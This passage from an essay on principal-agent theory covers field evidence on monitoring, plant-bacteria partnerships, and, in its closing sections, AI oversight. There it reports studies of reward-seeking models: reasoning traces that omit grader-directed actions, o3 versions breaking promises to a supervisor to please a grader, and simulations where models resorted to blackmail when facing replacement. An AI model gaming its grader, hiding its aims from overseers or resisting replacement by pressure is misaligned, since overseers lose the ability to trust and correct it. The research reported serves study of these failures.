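But a waiter with a hard job whose colleague reports an easy one gets $13.33 for $40 worth of work. If the jobs matched only 55% of the time, the deduction would have to be $110, and he would owe the owner money. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports that a seller cannot extract the full surplus if bidders dislike risk or if their losses are limited.

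Collusion is the main weakness of both schemes. Two waiters who slack and keep quiet each collect $12 without working, and if they work together every week, repeating this earns them more than a single $5 reward for betrayal. In the cellars, a waiter loses no money by lying, and his lie raises his friend's pay. If both always say "hard", each gets $46.67. Larionov notes that collusion is a particular concern in auctions that the same few bidders attend regularly. Fleckinger and colleagues mention it as a possible reason firms are reluctant to base pay on what coworkers say about each other.

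### Shared aims

A principal needs none of these devices if her agent shares her goals. He will use whatever he knows on her behalf, so his private knowledge helps her.

Contracts can sometimes make a principal and an agent who share a risky income rank gambles in the same way. Holmström mentions early work by Robert Wilson and Stephen Ross on when this happens. Suppose an investment manager does not mind the work, and he and his client feel the same about gaining or losing any given percentage of their wealth. If both have all their money in the fund, and he owns 2% of it and she owns 98%, the best investment for him is also the best for her. A bonus on profits alone would give them different preferences, because he would share the gains from a gamble but not the losses.

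More often, principals look for people who already share their aims, or try to instil those aims in others. The management scholars Lex Donaldson and James Davis set out *stewardship theory* in 1991. According to this theory, many executives identify with their company and want to run it well for its own sake. Political scientists have a related rule, the *ally principle*, which is to delegate to the candidate whose aims are closest to your own. The rule fits the case of the head chef, because the smaller his bias was, the less he cost the owner. But it is reliable only when the candidates are equally well informed. A loyal chef who typically misjudged the right amount to spend by $15,000 would be a worse choice than an expert who always overspent by $10,000.

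Training and professional norms can align the aims of many people. A hospital manager cannot judge a surgeon's decisions, but the surgeon has spent years learning standards from people who could. Those standards may differ from the manager's. For example, a doctor devoted to her patients may order tests that the manager would rather not pay for.

The principal must still work out who shares her aims, which is itself hidden information. Asking applicants doesn't help, because they will all say yes. A trial period is better, but less informative than it looks. Suppose 30% of applicants would work hard unwatched, and one applicant wins eight bookings out of ten during his trial. If applicants who would slack later also slacked during the trial, the owner could now be about 75% sure that he would work hard unwatched. But an applicant who knows she is judging him will work hard whatever his aims,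 so she should still be only 30% sure.

Accepting a sacrifice is harder to fake than claiming to be loyal. If a charity pays $40,000 for work that earns $50,000 elsewhere, people who care about its cause may accept, but most others will not. This fails if the job is so loosely supervised that a lazy person would value the leisure at more than the $10,000 in lost pay. An organisation that stops checking on its staff because they are loyal therefore becomes more attractive to disloyal applicants.

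The principal can also rely on people who have seen the agent when he had no reason to pretend, such as former colleagues. She then needs reliable information about his character, which is much less information than she would need about thousands of his decisions. But she can't be certain of his character, and his aims may change after she hires him. Even loyal subordinates can misunderstand their instructions, as Williamson assumes in his model of control loss.

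### When the gap returns

Full control does not logically require full information. The clearest counterexample is the sale of the booking, in which the owner never learns whether the waiter worked, but he still does exactly what she would have wanted.

The exceptions are narrow, however. Harris and Raviv proved that if the agent dislikes both effort and risk, and the principal cannot measure luck afterwards, observing his conduct could always make both of them better off. (They considered only pay that varies smoothly with the result, which rules out sudden penalties like the driver's fine.) A gap between wanted and actual behaviour tends to return under quite ordinary conditions:

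- Luck that nobody can measure affects the results, and no result proves slack.
- The agent dislikes risk, or has too little money to cover a loss.
- Part of what the principal cares about has no price or does not show up in the results.
- The relationship is short, either side is impatient, or the same bad luck persists from one review to the next.
- Agents can make deals with each other.
- The principal does not know the odds on which her scheme depends.
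- She cannot tell whether the agent shares her aims.

One of these conditions alone does not always cause a gap. An agent with no savings may still work well in a long relationship, and one who shares the principal's aims needs no stake. But many jobs meet several conditions at once. A hospital nurse, for example, has modest savings, works with close colleagues, and produces results that depend heavily on luck and are hard to price, so the hospital has to rely mostly on her professional standards and whatever supervision it can afford.

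## How large is the gap in practice, and does monitoring close it?

Agency loss is hard to measure because researchers usually know no more than the supervisor about what the agent did. The best studies collect evidence that no supervisor would normally pay for, such as by digging holes in finished roads or making surprise visits to schools for years. Many of these studies were done in poor countries, where the gaps are large and governments and charities have let economists choose at random whom to monitor.

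### Audits of village roads

A national programme in Indonesia gives villages money for small public works. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and the most common project was surfacing a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment with 608 of these villages on Java.

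To find out what each road had really cost, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in its surface and measure the layers. The survey teams also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material always gets lost, for example when sand blows off a truck, so he built four short test roads to measure normal losses. If a village claimed to have spent more than the engineers' estimate, he counted the difference as missing.

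Before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would definitely inspect their projects. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

| Share of reported spending that was missing | Usual chance of an audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main items in the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Main items in the road, culverts and walls | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Road materials only | 24.0% | 16.2% |
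| Unskilled labour only | 31.2% | 23.1% |

Making an audit certain reduced the loss by about 30%, but the true reduction for roads could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 17 percentage points. The level of loss in each group is less certain than the difference between the groups, because it depends on how well the test roads captured normal waste.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only after the engineers had finished measuring.

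Almost 20% was still missing when every project faced an audit, because the audits mostly found grounds for suspicion rather than proof. An auditor who finds no receipt for 300 sacks of cement can't be sure that anything was stolen, unlike an employer who finds her guard asleep and has all the proof she needs. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, and nearly all the faults were like the missing receipt. For example, the expense ledger broke the rules in half the villages, and 38% had not followed the procedure for inviting bids. The auditors were not simply corrupt, because villages that scored better on their paperwork checklist also had less money missing.

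Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main punishments were public embarrassment and lost votes. Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. This supports the theory that monitoring deters people more when they have more to lose.

Even in villages without a certain audit, the reported prices were almost exactly right, and all the loss came from inflated quantities. Quantities are harder to check than prices, because an auditor can easily find out what a truckload of gravel costs but can't easily tell how many truckloads went into a road.

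Some of the loss may also have shifted to jobs for relatives, since the auditors did not look at who was hired. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, about 30% of households had someone working on the road. If honest project heads were hiring relatives because they trusted them to work hard, they should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, but the audits had no clear effect on those people's chances. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence suggestive but far from conclusive.

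Each audit cost about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468. After accounting for the cost of raising taxes and the value of roads that last longer, he put the net benefit at about $250 per village. He also suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the gain for much less money.

### Asking the villagers to watch

Villagers lose when someone steals from their road, so they might be better monitors than distant officials. The project team had to explain its spending at three public meetings, but in Java it is rude to attend such a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In some villages, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. Attendance rose by about 40%, or 15 people.

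The invitations reduced missing labour spending by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Since labour made up only about a fifth of the cost of a road, the overall effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A common way to steal wages was to persuade people to work for nothing and then bill the project as if they had been paid. A worker who discovers this can demand his wages, whereas complaining about missing rock can only win a better road for everybody, so people may leave the complaint to someone else.

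In other villages, an anonymous comment form came with each invitation. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points when schools sent the forms home with pupils, although not every version of this estimate is statistically reliable. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed out the forms. The comments that came back from those forms were more favourable even though more money was missing, so the heads had apparently given them to people who liked the project.

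Two kinds of monitoring may also interfere with each other. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined Olken's experiment and found that involving villagers had a large effect where an audit was not certain, but no effect where it was. They argue that people may watch a project less closely when they know that professionals will check it.

### Cameras in the classroom

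Absence is easier to detect than theft. The charity Seva Mandir runs about 150 small village schools in Rajasthan, India. Each has one teacher and closes when that teacher is absent. In August 2003, teachers were absent on 44% of visits, even though the charity scolded those who were often away and threatened to dismiss them. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) tested a different approach.

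In 57 randomly chosen schools, the charity gave the teacher a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as worked if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees for a month with up to ten days of work, plus 50 rupees for each additional day. In the 56 comparison schools, teachers earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about $23 at the time.

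Over 30 months of surprise visits, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% of the time in the comparison schools. Almost a quarter of teachers in the comparison schools were absent more than half the time, but none of the teachers with cameras were. Teachers rarely cheated by leaving between the two photographs. Duflo and colleagues found 54 cases in the 1,337 days for which they had both photographs and a surprise visit.

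The programme combined closer monitoring with a new form of pay, and the pay rule made it possible to separate their effects. Suppose a teacher has been ill and has worked only five days by the 21st day of a 26-day month. Even if he comes every remaining day, he will finish with ten days and earn 500 rupees, the same as if he stayed at home. The camera still records his absences, but he has no money at stake until the new month starts. Teachers in this position were suddenly more likely to turn up when the month changed, while teachers who had already passed ten days were not.

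Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the teachers' daily decisions. When they removed the bonus from the model, it predicted about as much absence as they had seen in the schools without cameras. Monitoring alone therefore seems to have had little effect. The cameras mattered because they gave the charity attendance records reliable enough to base pay on.

The attendance bonus did not lead teachers to neglect what the camera could not record, contrary to what the theory of unmeasured tasks predicts. When their schools were open, these teachers were as likely as those in comparison schools to be in the classroom, using the blackboard or talking to the pupils. One possible reason, based on interviews, is that teaching took little extra effort once a teacher had made the journey. One teacher said he planned the day's activities while walking to school.

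Pupils in the camera schools received about 30% more days of teaching. A year into the programme, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. After two and a half years, they were also 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to a regular primary school.

The effect lasted, although it shrank. Four years after the programme began, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others.

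### Nurses and their supervisors

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how Seva Mandir also tried to reduce absence among government nurses in the same region. Surveys in 2002 and 2003 had found the village health posts closed 56% of the time. The charity installed a machine that stamped the date and time, and each nurse had to stamp a register three times on every monitored day. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose a day's pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, the government would suspend her.

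At posts with a single nurse, where the charity monitored only Mondays, the scheme worked well at first. During surprise Monday visits from May to October 2006, 59% of the monitored nurses were at work, compared with 30% of the others. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% for both groups. By July, the monitored nurses were present less often than the rest.

Official records show that the nurses' unexcused absences, which would have lost them pay, did not rise, but their "exempt days" did. A nurse could claim an exempt day for a meeting, a survey or immunisation work, and it counted as attendance. Her superiors at the local health centre were supposed to check these claims. Official meetings had not become more frequent, and most of the increase in exempt days was for fieldwork that nobody could verify. Machines also began to break, and some looked as if someone had thrown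 them against a wall.

The penalty rule made a little leniency very valuable. A nurse who misses seven of her 12 monitored days in a month should lose seven days' pay. If her supervisor excuses one of those absences, she has missed half the days, which is within the limit, and she loses nothing.

The head of the district had backed the penalties, so the health officials below him could hardly refuse to introduce them. But these officials also had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that granting exemptions was a convenient way to reduce the complaints without openly defying him. Everybody was officially following the rules, so he had no grounds for disciplining anyone.

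Patients put little pressure on the officials, since most had long since turned to private doctors and traditional healers.

The same charity recorded attendance for both the teachers and the nurses. In the schools, it also paid the teachers and wanted them to come. In the clinics, it could only pass its records to officials who had little to gain by acting on them. Nurses and teachers differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the officials explain the whole difference in results. But the nurses' attendance had nearly doubled while the penalties were enforced, which suggests that the main problem was with the officials responsible for enforcing them.

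This differs from the inspector who takes a bribe from a sleeping guard. The researchers reported no payments, and none were needed, because a supervisor who wants to avoid trouble will overlook lapses without being paid.

### Supervisors who cause the loss

A monitor can also do harm by checking too eagerly or too slowly. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, describes an experiment with about 600 officials who buy supplies for government offices in Punjab, Pakistan. Their purchases need approval from government accountants, who are supposed to prevent waste and theft. The researchers gave some officials more freedom from this control, offered others a bonus for good value, and gave a third group both.

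More freedom alone reduced the prices officials paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality. The saving was greatest where the accountant often held up approvals until the end of the financial year. Shops that expect to wait months for payment have reason to charge more. The bonus had little effect on average, but it lowered prices where the accountant did not cause delays. Officials can't respond to a bonus if the accountant controls whether their purchases go through.

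In Aghion and Tirole's theory, one reason to give an agent authority is that he will then take more initiative. The Pakistani results suggest another. If the monitor's own aims harm the principal more than the agent's do, she gains by shifting power from the monitor to the agent. In a made-up example, an official left alone wastes 10% of his budget. A strict accountant would cut the waste to 4%, but delays would raise prices by 9%, so the government would lose about 13% instead of 10%. With a prompt accountant, it would lose 4%.

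In 2018, Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger reported a similar pattern in the Nigerian civil service. They compared management practices in government organisations with the completion of more than 4,700 public projects, such as wells and schools. Organisations that gave their staff one standard deviation more autonomy completed about 18% more of their projects. Those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring completed about 14% fewer.

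This was not an experiment, so the failures could have led to the monitoring, since a ministry whose projects keep failing may watch its staff more closely. Rasul and Rogger compared similar projects in different organisations, which helps but cannot rule this out. The Pakistani study is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers randomly chose who received more freedom.

Both studies are consistent with the results from Java. The auditors there looked for known kinds of misconduct and could not hold up road construction, whereas the accountants in Pakistan could veto any purchase.

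### Who takes advantage of lax checking?

In the simplest theory, everybody slacks when they benefit from it. Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor tested this at an American company whose employees telephoned people to ask for donations. Employees' pay depended on how many people agreed to give, so they could earn more by falsely reporting that somebody had agreed. The company checked by calling back some of the people who had reportedly agreed.

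In their 2002 article, *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin and his colleagues studied a company that varied how closely it monitored employees at different call centres. A significant share of employees made more false claims when checking seemed to become laxer, but many others did not respond to the change. Those who took advantage tended to think the company treated its staff badly. Olken also cites the study as evidence that each increase in checking achieves less than the one before.

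If some workers would be honest anyway, money spent on checking them is wasted, but the company cannot easily tell who they are. The link between honesty and fair treatment suggests that treating workers fairly might also reduce the gap. But this is only a correlation, and dishonest employees may justify their behavior by believing that their employer deserves it.

### When control backfires

A worker who would have behaved well unwatched might also resent being checked. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) ran the best-known test of this, a laboratory experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired each agent with a principal and gave the agent 120 points. The agent could give any number of these to the principal, who received two points for each one given. A purely selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or require a minimum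 of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 10, the average gift was 17.5 points, compared with 23 when the principal left the choice open. Many agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Principals often seem to have expected this reaction. According to *Distrust*, an earlier draft by Falk and Kosfeld (2004), most principals chose not to restrict the agent and received more on average as a result.

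Control forces selfish agents to give something, but it discourages generous ones. Suppose that without control, 30 out of 100 agents would give nothing and the other 70 would give 30 points each, for an average of 21. With a minimum of 10, the selfish agents give 10. The average then falls to 17 if the generous agents take offence and give only 20, but rises to 22.6 if they are only mildly annoyed and give 28. A low minimum may be the worst choice, since it gains little from the selfish agents and can still offend the generous ones. In the experiment, the overall effect of control on principals' earnings did not consistently rise or fall as the minimum increased.

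The balance depends on how many people take offence and how strongly, so the result may differ between groups. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, using 364 participants in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Agents reacted to control, but mostly too weakly to make trust worthwhile for the principal.

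In 2011, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic reported experiments in which the hidden costs of control were smaller when the control seemed legitimate, either because it was not aimed at one particular agent or because it protected something that already belonged to the principal.

The cameras in Rajasthan may have caused so little resentment because the teachers already had a duty to come to work. In the laboratory, the agent owed the principal nothing, so the minimum turned a gift into an obligation. The teachers complained about details, such as losing a day's credit for closing the school five minutes too early, but generally accepted the principle. Some liked the scheme, because neighbours who knew that teachers lost pay for being absent stopped asking them to take on other duties.

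The laboratory results therefore suggest that a new rule can backfire when principals rely on agents to do more than the contract requires, especially if the rule would prevent only a little slack. They do not show that supervision usually backfires.

### Electronic monitoring

Software has made it much cheaper to record what workers do. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by their staff. Staff can steal by deleting an item from a bill after the customer has paid cash for it and keeping the money. The software reported suspicious patterns in the sales records to managers.

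Theft fell, but this saved little money. More importantly, revenue rose by about 7%. The researchers suggest that waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling food and drink, which also earned them bigger tips. The monitoring and the tips supported each other, since a waiter on a flat wage without tips would have had no such reason to sell more. But the restaurants did not install the software at random times, so something else may have contributed to the increase.

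Results across many workplaces are less encouraging. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined the results of earlier studies in a 2022 meta-analysis and found almost no relation between electronic monitoring and performance. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed. Both correlations were about 0.1 in size, so monitoring accounted for about 1% of the differences in satisfaction and stress between workers.

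An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. Electronic monitoring includes both tills that flag missing payments and programs that take pictures of a clerk's screen. The till gives a manager information he wants and can act on, but the pictures may mostly show whether the clerk keeps his mouse moving, which he will do if his pay depends on it.

People may also object more to being monitored by a machine than by a human supervisor. In experiments by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, published in 2024, participants felt less autonomy and complained more when an algorithm tracked their behaviour than when a person did. The difference largely disappeared when they believed the tracking was meant to help them improve, not to judge them. The restaurants used their software to detect theft, which few employees could openly defend. A system that scores every minute of an honest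 employee's day looks much more like the minimum requirement in the laboratory.

### What the studies count

These experiments mostly measure absence, theft and prices, because researchers can count them and compare them across many agents. The officials in Pakistan bought ordinary goods such as paper and pens, so researchers could tell whether two purchases were equivalent. Nobody could calculate the missing share as precisely for a diplomat, a surgeon or the research scientist with a private project. Existing estimates therefore come mainly from work that is relatively easy to check, and the loss in other work could be larger or smaller.

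Even a correctly measured activity may be only a small part of what the principal wants. The Indian government employed nurses to provide care, but in the months when they came to work most reliably, they treated no more patients than before. Open health posts had an average of less than one patient during surprise visits. If people didn't trust the nurses or want the kind of care they provided, attendance was not the main obstacle to better health. In the schools, pupils were waiting for the teacher, so the extra days produced extra learning.

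A fifth of reported spending was still missing even when an audit was certain. This gap is also measured against the first best, the outcome if supervisors could observe everything at no cost, so preventing some of the loss may have cost more than it saved.

Most of the experiments also ended before people had fully adapted to the monitoring. Olken warned that village officials who meet the same auditors every year may learn to bribe them, and suggested rotating the auditors. Stricter monitoring may also eventually change who applies for a job, driving away people who dislike supervision as well as people who hoped to steal, but few studies lasted long enough to see this. Banerjee and colleagues would have reported one of the most successful monitoring schemes on record if they had stopped after six months, before the results worsened.

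## Does the argument hold for agents that are not human?

The teachers, nurses and officials in these studies understood what their supervisors wanted and could choose not to do it. Most of the argument does not require an agent that can do either. In the first four steps, the agent encounters facts that the principal lacks, and taking them all in would be too much work for her. This can be true when the agent is a bacterium or a computer program. In the fifth step, the agent's aims differ from the principal's. This step can also apply to an agent without conscious aims, if something regularly pushes its behaviour away from what the principal would want. Natural selection does this to bacteria, and training can do it to programs.

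Other parts of the theory make further assumptions. Full control depends on what the principal would want, so it requires a principal who wants something. Bonuses and fines require an agent that responds to gains and losses.

### Plants and their bacteria

Peas can grow in soil with little nitrogen because bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, small lumps on the plants' roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which the plant uses, and the plant supplies them with carbon. Making ammonia takes a lot of energy, so a strain that makes less of it and uses the carbon to multiply could spread at the plant's expense.

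A pea plant cannot screen bacteria before they infect it, a problem an economist would call adverse selection. Underwood and Poole (2026) explain in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential of infecting rhizobia* that nodules form before the bacteria start to produce ammonia, so poor strains may get in as easily as good ones.

*Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) uses the theory of employment contracts to compare two explanations of why cheating does not ruin partnerships between hosts and bacteria. Under *host sanctions*, the host punishes cheats even though doing so harms the host itself. Under *partner fidelity feedback*, bacteria that help their host do better when the host does better, so no punishment is necessary. Weyl and colleagues found that punishment that harms the host is unlikely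 to evolve from scratch, and that the published data on legumes fit feedback and not sanctions.

Biologists who had worked on sanctions objected, and Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) answered in *Reply to Kiers et al* that the disagreement was partly about words. Both sides accepted that plants direct resources to the parts that repay them. Weyl and colleagues call this feedback, because a plant drops an unproductive nodule just as it drops a damaged branch, whatever the cause. They reserve the word "sanctions" for a host that infers what the bacteria did and punishes them for it, which requires the kind of commitment that the warehouse owner needed to keep checking on her guard. When the soil already contains plenty of nitrogen, a plant responding to feedback should shut down its nodules even though the bacteria in them are still producing, whereas a plant that punished only slacking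 should keep them.

On either account, the plant reacts to what each nodule delivers rather than to what the bacteria do, so the nearest human equivalent is pay by results. This works best when each nodule contains a single strain, because in a mixed nodule a poor strain may benefit from the output of a good one, like an idle member of a team that shares a bonus.

Underwood and Poole tested how finely peas discriminate between strains, using the size of a nodule as a measure of how much carbon it received. One strain produced about 67% as much as the best strain, and another about 43%. Nodules with the 67% strain were smaller than usual when the best strain occupied the other nodules, but not when the 43% strain did. Peas therefore seem to treat a strain according to how it compares with the others present. The results were the same when the researchers divided a plant's roots between two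 pots and put a different strain in each, so the comparison covers the whole root system.

A relative standard can fail when most agents perform poorly, as it did when the two waiters agreed to slack. Bacteria can escape punishment in this way without any agreement. The more nodules the 43% strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew, until they were almost as big as those of the best strain. Underwood and Poole suggest that a plant with mostly poor bacteria cannot meet its need for nitrogen if it cuts them off.

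Animals can have relationships that resemble employment. *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* describes a dominant male who gives a subordinate access to a resource that may help the subordinate reproduce. The subordinate would do worse if he left or the dominant male expelled him. No court enforces the arrangement, but the threat of expulsion works much like the threat of losing a well-paid job.

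### Evolution as a principal

Some economists treat evolution as the principal and the individual animal as its agent, to explain why people care about food, warmth and company when natural selection depends only on how many descendants they leave. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a talk at Simon Fraser University, presents this as a problem of information. Food has been good for survival over a long evolutionary history, but only the individual knows where the food is today. An individual who has an inborn taste for food and uses local knowledge to find it can make the best possible choice. The relevant knowledge never has to be held in one place, so this is another exception to the claim that full control requires full information.

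*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains that selection can shape tastes more easily than it can build in knowledge. People who like carrots a little more may have a few more surviving children, so selection can strengthen that taste. Building a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A would take far more trial and error. Animals therefore have to judge many situations with poor information, and their tastes partly make up for their mistakes.

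Suppose an animal can take a risk in order to eat. Let *δ* be its own estimate of how much eating would change its chance of surviving to reproduce, and let *y* be the strength of its taste for food, measured on the same scale. The animal eats whenever *y* + *δ* is above zero. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the true change in its chance averages:

1/6 + *δ*/2

When this animal judges that eating makes no difference, eating actually raises its chance by about 17 percentage points. The best taste for food makes it indifferent exactly where the true change is zero:

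1/6 − *y*/2 = 0, which means *y* = 1/3

So the animal should eat unless it thinks eating would lower its chance by more than 33 points. If its estimates were accurate, the best value of *y* would be zero, and it would eat only to survive. If they were less reliable, so that the true change averaged 1/6 + *δ*/4, the best *y* would rise to 2/3. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking as an extreme case. People can put off blinking for only a few seconds, and they seldom have good reason to think they should wait longer.

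In the earlier examples, supervisors lacked facts that their subordinates had. Here the gap is reversed, because the individual does not know a lesson contained in the history of its species. This is similar to the case of the restaurant owner who forgot to mention the window table, except that she could have told her waiter.

This theory calls evolution a "principal" only figuratively, since evolution has no purposes and observes nothing. The formula describes which tastes remain after many generations in which individuals with other tastes left fewer descendants. It assumes that small mutations can lead step by step to the best value. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes literal principals from figurative ones by testing whether someone has authorised an agent to act on their behalf and can withdraw the authorisation. Evolution and pea plants fail this test,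 but a person who gives a task to an AI system passes it.

### What the supervisor of an AI system cannot see

Many recent AI systems use *language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write text and operate tools such as a web browser. In a common arrangement, one model splits a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons the person or model in charge misses relevant information.

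A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. Suppose a supervising model can hold a million words, and each of its 20 subordinates reads a different 200,000 words of documents. Together they read four million words, so the supervisor has to rely on their reports or read the documents in batches. A program can work through batches all night, which a human supervisor would not do. But Rauba and colleagues point out that language models tend to lose track of information in long texts, and that a supervisor who reads everything has done much of the work it delegated.

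A model's internal computation is also hard to interpret. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file can read every number, but working out what they do together is very difficult. This is an unusually clear case of a supervisor being able to watch without understanding, just as the research scientist's managers could have stood in the laboratory all day and learned nothing.

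Reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not solve the problem, because that reasoning may leave out or misstate what led to the answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of an OpenAI model for signs that it was working to please the automatic grader that scored its answers. The model mentioned a grader in 30–32% of the transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed at least some of those actions.

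Finally, checking the work may take longer than doing it. Rauba and colleagues report that language models could complete tasks that take people about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier, and they expect checking to take more work as the tasks grow. Whether it does depends on the task. A program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however long the proof took to find. Software often comes with tests that run in minutes, but there is no such test for a recommendation to close a hospital ward.

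Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology will let AI systems observe each other completely. They reply that models hold some of what they know in internal states that others cannot easily read, and that newer designs may do more of their reasoning there instead of in words. Even an observer with access to those states could misread them. They add that monitoring would still take substantial resources even if complete observation were possible, so the information gap would probably persist.

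The first reply depends on how research into the inner workings of models turns out. The second is sound, but it does not determine how large the gap will be. In a hypothetical example, a person needs three hours at $50 an hour to review a model's work, while a second model can read all of it for $2. If a thorough review prevents $20 of losses on average, it is worth paying $2 for the model's review but not $150 for the person's. Cheap processing can therefore shrink the gap a great deal without closing it. The problem of the inspector also returns, because somebody has to know whether the second model is doing its job.

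### Incomplete instructions or acquired goals?

An information gap does the most harm when the agent's aims differ from the principal's. Employees already have their own aims when they are hired, but a model's tendencies come from its training, so it is less obvious why they would differ from what the principal wants.

One explanation is that developers cannot write down everything they want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the *reward function*, the rule that scores a program's behaviour during training, with an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. If the reward function does not mention vases, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told, because courts, customs and common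 sense fill the gaps in employment contracts. Recent language models have learned many of these customs from human writing, so ignorance of them is a smaller part of the explanation than it was in 2019, but a model may still not follow the customs it can describe.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also traces conflicting aims to incomplete instructions. In this account, an AI system has no values of its own, only the objectives people program into it, and nobody can specify these completely and correctly. LaCroix describes three *axes* along which a system can fail its principals. Its formal objective may be wrong, its principals may lack information about it, or it may serve some principals at the expense of others.

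LaCroix illustrates the first with software that directs police patrols. The purpose is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so the software learns from arrests. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 60% of the patrols for historical reasons and therefore produces about 60% of the arrests. If the software assigns patrols in proportion to arrests, it will send 60% of patrols to that district again the next year, and the arrest data will never show that the two districts have equal crime. Unlike the bank clerk in the earlier example, who could inflate the count of accounts, the software distorts its measure without any attempt to mislead, because its own patrol assignments affect where arrests are made.

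Rauba and colleagues put more weight on goals that models acquire in training without anyone choosing them. They cite simulations in which models faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and their company's. In some of these, models from every developer tested resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail.

Højmark and colleagues mention an older example that shows why a correct reward may not be enough. A program playing a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was exactly what its designers wanted, but it learned to run to the right instead. Suppose the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Running right and seeking the coin then earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor one over the other. If someone later moves the coin, the program runs past it.

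So better instructions will not always prevent divergence. LaCroix counts unexpected behaviour in new conditions as a problem of information, so the framework can accommodate the coin example. The cause still matters to a developer. If the reward is wrong, she should rewrite it, but if the reward is right and the program learned the wrong lesson, she needs more varied training or a way to find out what it learned.

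### Pleasing the grader

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

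Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and gave each version further training on a large collection of invented documents. According to one collection, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. According to the other, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then put the model in a situation where it could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

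| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken fewer promises in the first column than in the second, but the later version broke far more in the first. On 14 coding tasks, models also tended to side more with the grader as training went on, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the same period.

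These versions had not had the safety training that companies usually give a model before release, so the percentages do not describe o3 as people used it. The documents may also have had side effects, since both collections lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises, possibly by drawing attention to honesty. The contrast between the columns is therefore more informative than any single figure.

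A model that tries to satisfy its grader resembles the agent in the standard theory, who cares about his pay and not about his employer's purposes. Rauba and colleagues note that many models are trained explicitly to maximise a score, and argue that the assumption of a self-interested maximiser may fit such models better than people. If so, much of what economists know about badly chosen performance measures applies to them too. For instance, Højmark and colleagues found that training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points on new tasks.

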